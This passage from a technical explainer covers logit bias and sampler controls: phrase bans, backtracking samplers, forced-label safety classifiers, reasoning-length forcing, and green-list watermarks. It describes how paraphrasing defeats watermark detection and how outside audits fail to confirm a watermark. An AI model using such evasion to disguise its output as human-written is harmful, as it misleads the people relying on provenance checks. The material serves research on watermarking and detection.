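Machine translation software had similar bans earlier. *ParaBank* (2019), a large collection of automatically generated paraphrases, used them in Sockeye, an open-source toolkit. Sockeye relies on beam search, which develops several candidate sentences in parallel and returns the best one. Users could require or forbid certain words or sequences, and the program looked for the best sentence that met those conditions.

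Sequence bans have two weaknesses. Each ban matches only one way of splitting the text into tokens, so the model can still write the same word using a split that isn't on the list. A ban also blocks only the last token of the sequence. If the banned phrase is "voice barely above a whisper", the model can still write "voice barely above a" and end with another word, perhaps "murmur", which leaves the cliché in place. Ahmed and colleagues make the same point about a sentence that starts "He's full of" and is heading for an obscenity. When the ban takes effect, the sentence is already an insult and only the final word can change. The ban therefore also changes the relative likelihood of the complete answers it allows.

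### Samplers that back up and try again

A backtracking sampler lets the model finish the banned phrase, then returns to where the phrase began and tries again. Paech and colleagues built one to remove "slop", the stock phrases that make text recognisable as machine-written. They found the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often in creative writing by Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, as in human text.

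The sampler works as follows:

1. The model generates text as usual, and the sampler stores the probabilities of the likeliest tokens at each position.
2. The sampler scans the text for banned words, phrases and regular expressions, which are search patterns with variable parts.
3. When it finds a match, it discards the text from the first token of the match onwards.
4. It lowers that token's probability and draws again from the stored list.
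5. If the same token comes up anyway, the sampler accepts the phrase at that position, which prevents an endless loop.

The user sets the strength of the ban with a number s between 0 and 1, and the sampler multiplies the first token's probability by 10^(−10s) before it redraws. This has the same effect as a logit bias of about −23s at one position only. Setting s to 1 rules the token out in practice.

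Paech and colleagues call a ban at lower strength a soft ban. In their example, a user asks for an essay on tapestry weaving, and the banned word "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, while the next candidate, "Mural", has 0.0005. At s = 0.2, the sampler cuts 0.99 to 0.0099. "Mural" is then only 5% as likely as "Tapestry", and a min-p setting of 0.1 excludes it, so the essay can mention tapestries. In an ordinary story, where other words would fit nearly as well, the same cut would usually lead the sampler to choose another word.

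Paech and colleagues compared the sampler with other methods, using lists of about 2,000, 4,000 and 8,000 patterns. For each condition, Gemma 3 12B wrote stories for 1,000 prompts, and GPT-5 graded the writing. The unmodified model scored 67.8 out of 100. The sampler removed every banned pattern, and its stories scored slightly higher. With a plain token ban at −100, the score fell to 28 on the longest list, and the text became repetitive, misspelt and incoherent. Paech and colleagues consider token banning unusable even with 2,000 patterns.

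They also tested two ways of training the model to avoid the patterns, both of which require access to its weights. Their own method, final token preference optimization, adjusts the model only at the points where a banned pattern would begin. It removed 83% to 92% of the patterns and kept the score within about one point of the original. Direct preference optimization, a widely used training method, removed 81% to 82% and lowered the score by 5 to 13 points.

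The result for token bans has limited generality because the experiment blocked the first token of each of thousands of patterns, which removed the beginnings of many ordinary words. Few applications need a list that long, and a careful ban on ten single-token words should do much less harm. The comparison also omits the sequence ban described above, which would have left most of those first tokens available. The evidence for the sampler comes from its developers and relies on another model's ratings of writing quality.

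When a prompt asked for a story that used a banned phrase exactly three times, a soft ban with s = 0.4 allowed the phrase. The same setting still removed about 90% of banned patterns in normal writing. The sampler also worked with regular expressions, removing every "not X, but Y" sentence from the output of a small Qwen model. A list of token IDs could not do this because the words in such sentences vary.

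Backtracking slows generation, cutting throughput on an Nvidia H100 chip by 69% with 1,000 banned patterns and by 96% with 8,000. Paech and colleagues regard these as worst cases, because most applications would need far shorter lists. Their API version also loses some speed because it generates text in chunks and checks for banned patterns only after each chunk. Applications that show text as the model writes it have to hold back the last few words, since they can't take back a phrase the user has already read.

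The API version needs an endpoint that returns the most likely tokens with their logprobs and can continue a partly written text. Many recent hosted models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, lack one or both of these features, so backtracking is mostly used with open-weight models. ExLlama, an open-source inference library, has a similar feature that bans strings outright.

### A comparison of prompts, token bans and backtracking

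A developer could also tell the model not to use the word. *Don't Say It!* (Candussio, Padovani and colleagues, 2026) compared this with a token ban and a backtracking sampler in Taboo, a game in which a player describes a word without using certain forbidden words. The paper tested two open-weight models on 194 Italian game cards.

Their token ban masks every token that is a prefix of a forbidden word's stem and every token that starts with such a stem. This prevents the model from spelling a forbidden word in pieces, since the first piece would always be a prefix of that word. The backtracking version lets the model complete a word, then compares its stem with the forbidden ones. If it matches one, the method returns to the start of the word and blocks the token used there.

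The table gives the percentage of descriptions that contained no forbidden word, no related form of one, and not the answer itself.

| Model | No instruction or ban | Prompt | Token ban | Backtracking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34.0 | 91.2 | 98.5 | 96.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b, no reasoning | 24.7 | 72.2 | 82.5 | 82.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, with reasoning | 34.0 | 97.4 | 92.3 | 87.1 |

The token ban kept out every forbidden word, so all the rule violations under it were of other kinds. With the obvious clue words blocked, gpt-oss-20b without reasoning wrote the answer itself, which was not on the ban list, in 17.5% of its descriptions, compared with 3.1% when it had only the prompt. A ban list has to include any word that would spoil the game, such as the answer, from the start.

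For the model with reasoning, a plain instruction worked better than either ban. This is useful for hosted reasoning models, which often don't support logit bias. However, the study covers only fairly small models and one game in one language.

The token ban blocked 469 tokens per card on average, out of a vocabulary of about 262,000. On one card it blocked 2,171, because the forbidden phrase "per la miseria" contains the common Italian words "per" (for) and "la" (the). The ban removed both, along with unrelated words that start with the same letters, such as "larghezza" (width). Backtracking left all of these available, but it did not score higher in the table.

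With both decoding methods, the model sometimes switched from Italian to another language. This happened in about 6% of the descriptions that Candussio and colleagues checked from these conditions, and in none of those from the prompt condition. Still, eight human players guessed the answer more often from descriptions written under a ban (38%) than from those written with only the prompt (23%). Candussio and colleagues suggest that a model given only an instruction becomes overcautious and gives vaguer clues.

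### Ban lists as content filters

In 2020, Gehman and colleagues tested whether banning swearwords and slurs would make GPT-2 less offensive. They gave the model 100,000 sentence openings from the web and had it continue each one 25 times, writing up to 20 tokens each time. An automated scorer called Perspective API rated the results. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 continuations counted as toxic.

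| Version of GPT-2 | Toxic openings | Non-toxic openings |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 88% | 48% |
| Word filter | 81% | 43% |
| Learned bias on every token | 80% | 39% |
| Further training on non-toxic text | 59% | 23% |

The word filter is the sequence ban described earlier. The learned bias is a form of logit bias covering the whole vocabulary, which Gehman and colleagues trained to favour tokens typical of non-toxic text and added at every step. It did only slightly better than the filter. Further training reduced toxicity much more, but the model still produced something toxic for 59% of the toxic openings.

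Newer models produce less toxic text to begin with, but a word ban still reduces it only modestly. Ahmed and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on the same collection of openings. The ban reduced the probability of a toxic continuation from 38.3% to 32.4% for toxic openings and from 7.6% to 6.9% for non-toxic ones. Their own method, which revises whole sentences to satisfy the same ban, reduced these probabilities to 28.0% and 6.4%. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for GPT-2, partly because the paper gives the number of continuations per opening as 5 in one place and 25 in another.

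A ban can also be more effective when combined with another method. *Large Language Models can be Strong Self-Detoxifiers* (2024) reports results for Llama 2 with SASA, a method that steers the model away from toxic text. On a difficult set of openings, adding a word filter cut the rate of toxic output from 94% to 50% with SASA at its weakest setting, and from 45% to 8% at its strongest. But perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, more than doubled in both cases, which suggests less fluent writing. Ahmed and colleagues found that their ban barely changed perplexity, so the increase seems to depend on the word list and on how the filter works.

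The Perspective-based tests probably overestimate the benefit of a word ban. Gehman and colleagues acknowledge that automated detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs and can miss subtler bias. Removing the swearwords lowers the score even if the rest of the message stays the same. A list of banned words has no effect on an insult in ordinary vocabulary, such as a statement that people of a certain religion don't belong in the country.

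## Forcing an answer from a fixed set and controlling how long a model reasons

Logit bias can turn a language model into a classifier that always answers with one of the developer's labels. On open-weight models, biasing or masking a few other tokens can also lengthen or shorten the reasoning the model writes before its answer.

### Classification with a single token

A developer who wants to sort news articles into sports, arts and business can do it with one output token per article:

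1. Choose labels whose first tokens differ in the model's own tokenizer.
2. List the labels in the prompt and ask for one of them and nothing else.
3. Put the same large positive bias on the first token of each label.
4. Limit the output to one token and switch hidden reasoning off, since reasoning tokens could use up the limit.
5. Convert the returned token back to its label.

A label can span several tokens if its first token distinguishes it from the other labels. In the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs for specific tokens, not just top tokens*, a developer's script identifies "thesis" and "whitepaper" by their first tokens, "th" and "white". A fragment as short as "th" can also begin words outside the list, which may inflate that label's score. Labels that are whole words in a single token avoid this problem.

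Equal biases rule out other answers without favouring any label. Suppose that, without a bias, the first token is "sports" with a probability of 0.30, "arts" with 0.10 and "business" with 0.05. The remaining 0.55 belongs to words such as "This", which would start a sentence. With the same bias b on all three labels, they keep their proportions while everything else shrinks. If L is the labels' combined probability, label i ends up with

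p_i·e^b / (L·e^b + 1 − L)

For a large b, this is almost exactly p_i / L. The probabilities of the three labels rise to 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11, and "sports" is still three times as likely as "arts".

The one-token limit is necessary when the bias is large. As in the +100 test, the token that ends the answer receives no bias, so without the limit the model would write label after label. OpenAI describes a bias of 100 as "exclusive selection" of the token.

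### What a forced label hides

A forced label looks the same whether or not the model was likely to produce one of the allowed labels without the constraint. In the invented figures below, a safety classifier labels two messages. Without the constraint, the model would almost certainly have written something other than a label for message B, perhaps that the message was empty or that it couldn't judge.

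| | "safe" | "unsafe" | Anything else | Forced result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.01 | "safe", 0.67 to 0.33 |
| Message B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | "safe", 0.67 to 0.33 |

A schema that lists the permitted answers has the same flaw, because it also removes every other option.

The simplest remedy is to add a label such as "unclear" or "neither", with its own token and the same bias. This only helps if the prompt explains when to use it. Developers can also resend a sample of messages without the bias and with a longer output limit to see what the model writes. If the API returns logprobs, they can add up the labels' probabilities in an unbiased request. A low total means that the bias is forcing the answer. A developer in the forum thread claims that OpenAI leaves special tokens, such as the one that starts a function call, out of the reported probabilities and rescales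 the rest. If that is correct, the total could look higher than it is.

### Setting a decision threshold

With equal biases and greedy decoding, the classifier returns whichever label is more likely. This is often the wrong rule for a safety check, where missing an unsafe message may be far worse than flagging a safe one. A developer can change the threshold without logprobs by giving "unsafe" a slightly larger bias than "safe".

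Let p be the share of "unsafe" in the two labels' combined probability. The gap between two logits is the logarithm of the odds, so the logit for "unsafe" exceeds the logit for "safe" by ln(p / (1 − p)), which is negative when p is below one half. An extra bias b on "unsafe" makes it the higher of the two when

ln(p / (1 − p)) + b > 0

To flag messages from a probability t upwards, the developer sets the left side to zero at p = t, which gives

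b = ln((1 − t) / t)

For t = 0.10, b is ln 9, or about +2.2. For t = 0.50 it is zero, and for t = 0.01 it is about +4.6.

The threshold can be set from the harm each error does. If a miss does harm M and a false alarm does harm F, flagging a message has an expected harm of (1 − p)·F, and letting it through has an expected harm of p·M. Flagging does less expected harm when p is above F / (F + M), and with that threshold the formula reduces to b = ln(M / F). If a miss is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, the right bias is again +2.2.

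The following counts are invented to illustrate the effect. They assume 1,000 messages, of which 100 are unsafe.

| Threshold | Extra bias on "unsafe" | Flagged | False alarms | Misses | Cost if a miss counts as 9 false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 80 | 10 | 30 | 280 |
| 0.10 | +2.2 | 150 | 60 | 10 | 150 |
| 0.01 | +4.6 | 300 | 202 | 2 | 220 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.10 catches 20 more unsafe messages but adds 50 false alarms. Lowering it further to 0.01 catches only eight more and adds another 142 false alarms.

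The extra bias is added to the shared bias that rules out other answers. OpenAI caps biases at 100, so a developer can't send 100 for "safe" and 102.2 for "unsafe", but 30 and 32.2 work just as well. Smaller numbers also reduce rounding errors if the server adds the biases in a low-precision format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 64 and 128 are 0.5 apart, so an intended difference of 2.2 could become 2 or 2.5.

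The formula also assumes greedy decoding, which usually means setting the temperature to 0. One developer in the forum thread reported that OpenAI's Chat Completions API ignored logit bias whenever a request set temperature or top-p. Repeating the +100 test with the temperature set to 0 is an easy way to check this. At a temperature of 1, there is no sharp threshold. With a bias of +2.2, the model would flag a message at p = 0.10 in about half of all requests, so a developer would need a majority vote over several requests to approximate the greedy result.

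### How far to trust the label probabilities

The formula makes the classifier flag a message when the model's own probability that the message is unsafe reaches 0.10. It doesn't guarantee that one in ten messages with that probability is unsafe. Developers shouldn't assume that a forced label's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that they match the observed frequencies.

In an informal test in the forum thread, a developer gave a model ten document types, told it that there was no document and asked it to pick any type at random. An even choice would have given each type 10%, but the model gave "article" 67.7% and "blog" 32.0%. A high label probability can therefore mislead, because it may reflect a preference for a word even when there is nothing to classify. The test used a single prompt and didn't measure calibration on real documents.

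The same request set a bias of −100 on "blog" and +20 on "manual", with no visible effect on the reported probabilities. This alone is weak evidence that the server ignored the bias, because an API may report probabilities from before the bias is applied. But when the developer explicitly asked for "blog", the model returned it despite the ban, so the server was probably ignoring the setting.

A developer can check calibration without logprobs by running a set of hand-labelled messages at several biases. Messages flagged at +2.2 but not at 0 have p between 0.10 and 0.50. In the invented example, 20 of these 70 messages are unsafe, or 29%, which is inside that range, so the probabilities look reasonable there. If only 5% had been unsafe, the model would be overestimating the risk, and the developer should ignore the formula and choose the bias with the lowest weighted total of misses and false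 alarms on the labelled set. The set should resemble real traffic, because a bias that works on an even mix of safe and unsafe messages may raise too many false alarms when unsafe ones are rare.

Letting the model reason before it chooses may not remove its biases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested models from four families on short scenarios, each with a neutral version and a version designed to trigger a cognitive bias. Across 12,350 calls, the models answered on a fixed scale, with reasoning limits from 0 to 8,192 tokens. No family's reasoning model was less biased than its non-reasoning counterpart, and no model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned for longer.

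### Stopping or extending the reasoning

Open-weight reasoning models write their reasoning, then a special end-of-thinking token, then the answer. A user who controls the sampler can mask that token to keep the model reasoning, or insert it to end the reasoning and start the answer. Providers of hosted reasoning models generally hide the reasoning and offer only an effort setting to control its length.

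In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) controlled how long a model reasons with a method they called budget forcing. They trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with reasoning generated by a Google Gemini model. To cap the reasoning, they inserted the end-of-thinking token when the model reached the limit. To extend it, they suppressed that token and appended "Wait". In one example, the model first counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" it reread the question and found three.

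Budget forcing raised the model's accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American school mathematics competition. The model answered each problem once, so the gain was two problems. Muennighoff and colleagues also compared different ways of blocking the model's first two attempts to stop. MATH500 is another set of competition problems, and GPQA Diamond contains 198 difficult science questions.

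| When the model tries to stop | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it stop | 50.0 | 93.0 | 57.6 |
| Suppress the token, add nothing | 50.0 | 90.2 | 55.1 |
| Suppress it and add "Alternatively" | 50.0 | 92.2 | 59.6 |
| Suppress it and add "Hmm" | 50.0 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Suppress it and add "Wait" | 53.3 | 93.0 | 59.6 |

Masking the end-of-thinking token alone lowered two of the three benchmark scores and left the third unchanged. Scores rose slightly when words were added as well, but the gains levelled off after about six interventions. Suppressing the token too often sent the model into repetitive loops.

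Budget forcing controlled length much better than instructions did. When the prompt stated a token limit, the model stayed within it in only two of five settings, because it couldn't count its own tokens reliably.

A fixed bias map can't enforce a token budget. *Test-Time Scaling of Reasoning Models for Machine Translation* (2025) describes a logits processor that counts the reasoning tokens. At about 95% of the budget, it starts raising the logits for a line break and the end-of-thinking token, which gives the model a chance to finish its current line of reasoning. At the limit, it forces the model to output both.

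Later studies found little benefit in making models reason for longer:

- *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports that adding "Wait" can raise, lower or leave accuracy unchanged, because models often switch back and forth between answers. It attributes most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning in such experiments to the low scores of models that were cut off early.
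- In *The Markovian Thinker* (2025), repeated forcing increased the average reasoning of a small model, R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens on AIME 2024. Accuracy fell steadily, often because the extra text replaced useful partial work.
- *Budget Internalization* (2026), which studies models trained under a fixed token budget, found that forcing added about 2,600 tokens per answer at a limit of 64,000 without restoring the benefit of longer reasoning.

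*Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaced "Wait" with a special token trained for the purpose. The token increased the gains where "Wait" already helped but brought no significant improvement elsewhere.

Forcing an early answer has better support, at least when the token limit is tight. *Budget Internalization* gave Qwen3.5-4B a total of 4,216 tokens per problem. The model answered 0.6% correctly with ordinary decoding and 9.4% when the sampler forced it to answer before the limit. Much of this gain is expected because an unfinished answer counts as wrong and a forced guess is sometimes right. The advantage shrank to about four percentage points once ordinary decoding answered 65% of problems correctly.

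Stopping early can also help when the model has plenty of tokens left. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on theory-of-mind questions, which ask what the people in a story believe or intend. On ToMATO, one of the simpler benchmarks, a suitable limit consistently gave better results than letting the models decide when to stop. But users have to tune the limit for each model and task. On another benchmark, HiToM, the best limit was 1,000 tokens for an 8B Qwen model and 2,000 for a 32B one.

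### Banning "Wait"

Reasoning models often write "Wait" or "Hmm" before checking a finished step. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, banned such words to save tokens, a method they call NoWait. They collected words, including "but", "however", "maybe" and "check", that occurred often in the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a Qwen model. They then searched each model's vocabulary for every token containing one of these words, removed false matches such as "Ohio" for "oh", and gave the rest a large negative logit.

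| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, NoWait | Tokens, normal | Tokens, NoWait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2024 | 73.3 | 71.3 | 14,142 | 11,907 |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 68.0 | 15,240 | 10,548 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2024 | 70.0 | 69.3 | 15,161 | 11,185 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 59.3 | 62.7 | 16,257 | 12,490 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2024 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 12,720 | 10,732 |
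| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 66.7 | 64.4 | 14,987 | 12,930 |

The ban cut token use by 14% to 31% in these tests, while accuracy changed little in either direction. With five runs on 30 problems, two percentage points is only three answers, so the small gains aren't evidence that the ban improves reasoning.

Other models lost more accuracy. On EMMA-mini, a visual reasoning benchmark, the ban shortened Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking's output by 60% but also lowered its accuracy from 34.8% to 27.5%. Three smaller Qwen3 models, which had learned to reason by imitating a larger model's output, lost more than 12 percentage points on AIME 2025. Wang, Feng and colleagues suggest that such models depend more on the wording of the reasoning they learned from.

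In *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026) tested a similar ban on two models that had also learned by imitation. They used a sequence ban and a longer word list, including "I", "we" and "let". BIG-Bench Hard and MMLU-Pro cover general reasoning and academic subjects, and GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems.

| Model | Condition | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
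|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Normal | 28.0 | 7.7 | 15.1 | 78.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Ban | 28.5 | 8.9 | 10.1 | 75.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Normal | 63.7 | 38.7 | 21.6 | 91.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Ban | 66.0 | 41.5 | 23.4 | 89.5 |

The 7B model improved on three of the four benchmarks, which seems to contradict the large losses under NoWait. However, Yu and colleagues limited answers to 4,096 tokens, compared with 32,768 in the NoWait tests. In *The Markovian Thinker*, the smaller model averaged at least 17,000 reasoning tokens on AIME 2024, so the 4,096-token limit must have cut off many answers. A ban that shortens the reasoning would help more answers finish within the limit, even if it made the reasoning slightly worse.

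When Yu and colleagues instead banned random words or equally common words, scores were generally lower, so the results depend on which words the sampler blocks.

A model can still check its work when "Wait" is banned. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the model wrote that there must be a mistake in its understanding, reread the problem and corrected its answer. On GSM8K, the 7B model kept checking its work in almost all the answers where it had done so before the ban. A prompt telling it to avoid the banned words reduced checking much more on that benchmark, but in some other tests the same prompt made "wait" more frequent.

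The position of "wait" in the reasoning may explain some of the mixed results. *Oops, Wait* (2026) tracked the probability of the answer during the reasoning and found that it often jumps suddenly. Before the jump, "wait" tends to introduce a new idea or a correction. Afterwards, it mostly introduces a repeated check. A ban over the whole text blocks both uses, but only the later ones are likely to be redundant. *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) makes the related criticism that NoWait can disrupt the reasoning and lower accuracy. This criticism is not independent, because the paper proposes a competing method that leaves the words in place and uses them as a signal to check whether the model has reasoned enough.

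Models also differ in how often they use "wait". Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, traced the word through 120 models and model versions and found that it comes mostly from training data. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, rarely introduces it. In 18 training runs that started from models that didn't use the word, accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed almost absent in 17 of them. One of these models, Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, wrote it four times in 2.4 million tokens, so banning it there would change almost nothing. QwQ-32B used it 4.4 times per 1,000 tokens and the newer Qwen3.8-27B used it 0.9 times, so a ban would probably save less on the newer model.

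In some models, the word "wait" carries information about errors. Kou and colleagues inserted an arithmetic mistake into the reasoning of an OLMo-3 model trained with reinforcement learning. The model wrote "wait" shortly afterwards in 73.7% of cases, compared with 25.4% when the reasoning was correct. Banning the word would remove that signal for anyone who reads the reasoning to spot mistakes, even if the answers stayed just as accurate.

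### Penalising changes of approach

Reasoning models can also fail by giving up on a good idea too soon. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied QwQ-32B-Preview and DeepSeek-R1 on difficult mathematics and science questions. Two other models judged that more than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one line of reasoning that could have led to the correct answer. In one case, QwQ-32B-Preview started correctly, then changed its approach repeatedly over about 7,000 more tokens and ended with a guess.

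Their remedy is a small negative bias on words that signal a new approach, such as "alternatively". For the first 600 tokens of each approach, the sampler subtracts 3 from the logits of these tokens, which cuts their odds to about 5% of what they were. After that, the model can change approach without penalty. The penalty has to restart with each new approach, so it needs a logits processor.

| Model | AIME 2024, normal | AIME 2024, penalty | Switching words, normal | Switching words, penalty |
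|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 38.3 | 44.1 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 61.4 | 64.1 | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 73.8 | 74.8 | 13.8 | 5.7 |

These averages come from 32 answers per problem, so they are less noisy than single runs. But accuracy didn't rise in proportion to the drop in switching. DeepSeek-R1 used less than half as many switching words and gained one percentage point, while QwQ-32B-Preview used only slightly fewer and gained almost six. Wang, Liu and colleagues had tuned the penalty on QwQ-32B-Preview, using earlier AIME problems, which may have favoured that model. Prompting DeepSeek-R1 to finish every idea lowered its accuracy to 72.4%.

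*SmartSwitch* (2025) tested the penalty separately and found a smaller gain on AIME 2024, from 28.9% to 31.3%. Its own method, which encourages the model to explore promising ideas further, reached 40.0%. The paper attributes the difference to the penalty discouraging the model from abandoning any approach, whether promising or bad.

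## Safety layers that need per-token access

Like the penalty on words that start a new line of reasoning, several safety methods need a bias that changes as the text grows. They act while the model is choosing each token, so outside developers can use these methods only if the server lets them read or change the token scores at each step. Filters that check a finished answer don't need this access.

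Published studies have tested the methods below, mostly on open-weight models. Watermarking leaves a statistical trace that lets a program recognise machine-written text. Guidance uses small models to steer a larger one away from toxic or false statements. Refusal tokens adjust how often a model declines a request.

### How a green-list watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, built a watermark out of a logit bias. Before each new token, the sampler takes these steps:

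1. It computes a hash of the previous token, a number that looks random but is always the same for the same token.
2. It uses the hash to seed a random number generator, which puts a fixed share γ of the vocabulary on a green list and the rest on a red list.
3. It adds a bias δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the resulting probabilities.

The effect follows the formula for a single biased token, with p as the combined probability of all green tokens. If "dog" is the only green token among the five pets, a bias of 2 raises its probability from 0.25 to 0.71. After a different word, "dog" may be red and "cat" green, so the watermark doesn't favour any one animal over a long text.

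The bias has little effect where only one continuation makes sense. If a red token has a probability of 0.999, the same bias lowers it only to 0.993. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter version that bans red tokens outright, but it damages ordinary text. For example, the model can't write "Barack Obama" if "Obama" is red after "Barack".

To detect the watermark, a program needs the tokenizer, the hash function and the random number generator, but not the model. It rebuilds the green list for each position and counts how many tokens are green. In text written without the list, the green share should be close to γ. The z-score measures how far the count lies above that expectation, in standard deviations:

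z = (G − γT) / √(T·γ·(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of tokens and G is the number of green ones. For a text of 200 tokens with a green share of 0.25, the expected number of green tokens by chance is 50, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.25 × 0.75), or 6.12. If the detector finds 90, the excess of 40 gives a z of about 6.5. Unwatermarked text would reach that count less than once in a billion times, provided its tokens fall on the green list independently.

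Kirchenbauer and colleagues flag a text when z exceeds 4, which corresponds to about three false alarms in 100,000 texts. For the example above, that means at least 75 green tokens. Repetition can break the assumption of independence. If a human writer uses "Barack Obama" many times and "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", every repeat adds to the green count. Counting each word pair only once fixes this.

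In the main test, OPT-1.3B, an early open-weight model, wrote about 500 news-style texts of 200 tokens each, with γ at 0.5 and δ at 2. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance. The detector found 98.4% of the texts. Most of the texts it missed had few choices of wording, such as passages the model had memorised. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues left out the quarter of texts with the least varied choices, the detector found all the others.

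### Paraphrasing and text quality

A watermark weakens when someone rewrites the text, because the new words no longer follow the green lists. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) measured the effect with AUC, the probability that a watermarked text scores higher than an unmarked one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Machine paraphrasing lowered AUC by 0.05 to 0.15 at about 200 tokens. By 600 tokens, AUC was above 0.9 again, because even a weak bias becomes detectable over enough text.

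*Watermark under Fire* (2024) reports a much worse outcome. After a strong language model paraphrased texts that the detectors had caught, every scheme in the comparison detected fewer than 30% of them. The two results use different measures. AUC shows whether marked texts tend to score higher than unmarked ones, while a detection rate counts only the texts above a strict threshold. Paraphrasing can push most marked texts below the threshold and still leave them scoring somewhat higher than unmarked ones. The detection rate is more relevant to anyone judging a single short text.

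Raising δ makes the watermark easier to detect but alters the model's output more. *MarkTune* (2025), which proposes a competing scheme, found that the green-list watermark was detected reliably but substantially raised perplexity. None of the watermarks it compared noticeably lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but that may be too coarse a measure. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, cites Tu and colleagues, who found that watermarked models follow instructions less well, and Verma and colleagues, who found changes in alignment that varied by model.

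### Who can apply a watermark

The original green-list method needs a new bias for every token. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simpler variant that uses a single secret green list as its key for the whole text. In principle, a developer could send this list to a hosted model as an ordinary bias map.

The main obstacle is the size of the logit bias map. With a green share of 0.25, the list would have about 12,500 entries for GPT-3's vocabulary and about 65,000 for Gemma 3's, which may be more than an API allows. A shorter list of common words would fit, but fewer tokens in each answer would carry the watermark signal. A permanent list also favours the same words in every answer, which readers could eventually notice.

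Providers don't face these limits because they control the sampler. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains that Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). SynthID-Text changes only the sampling procedure, not training. It uses a secret key and the preceding few words to decide the random choice between plausible tokens, rather than adding a fixed bonus to tokens on a green list.

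Anthropic says the watermark has no practical effect on quality, and cites a Google test on live Gemini traffic in which users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference. Such ratings would probably miss small losses in quality. Anthropic acknowledges that the signal is weak in short texts, and in factual passages and code, where the model has few equally good words to choose from.

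The EU's voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content has a matching exception. According to the law firm Freshfields, it calls for watermarks only on free-form text longer than 200 tokens. Support varied between signatories in mid-August 2026. Search Engine Journal's *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship* reports that Google marked text from its Gemini app, while OpenAI's provenance page covered images and audio but not text.

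Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, in a copy of 3 December 2026, lists text watermarks for every Claude model in its table. Its warning about non-default sampling settings applies to Sonnet 4.6 and five other older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. The warning fits the mechanism, since temperature, top-p and top-k change the random draw that carries the mark, and at a temperature of 0 there is no draw. A green-list bias still works at a temperature of 0 because it can change which token ranks first.

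Outsiders have trouble confirming that such a watermark is present. In September 2026, Desyatirikov applied a published test that needs no key to Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked. The test has the model copy a sentence and then choose one of four words, and checks whether its preferences shift with the preceding text. It gave no positive result in ten configurations, although it detected SynthID-Text on a small local model. Desyatirikov showed that a watermark can go undetected if the sampler skips it after repeated text and counts text copied from the prompt as repeated, because the copying then switches the watermark off at the point the test measures.

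A redesigned test found a shift on Fable and none on two Claude models that were presumably not watermarked at the time. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and the refusal rate varied across conditions, so the result was inconclusive under the plan fixed in advance. A Qwen model with no watermark also showed a shift of similar size. Until auditors can use Anthropic's detector, which is in private preview, the main evidence is Anthropic's own statement.

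Developers can add their own watermark to a hosted model's output after it is generated. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) describes how a second model, controlled by the developer, rewrites the text in chunks and applies the watermark as it writes. This method doesn't need access to the first model's scores, but it requires a second round of generation, and the rewriting may introduce errors.

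### Guidance by small models

A watermark bias ignores what the words mean. Guidance computes a bias from meaning, by comparing two small models that differ only in their training. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *DExperts*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on non-toxic online comments, which they call the expert, and another on toxic comments, the anti-expert. At every step, both small models and the large one read the same text, and the sampler combines their logits:

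z_new = z + α·(z⁺ − z⁻)

Here z comes from the large model, z⁺ from the expert and z⁻ from the anti-expert, and α sets the strength of the adjustment. The figures below are invented, and are for possible continuations of "People who disagree with me are", with α set to 2.

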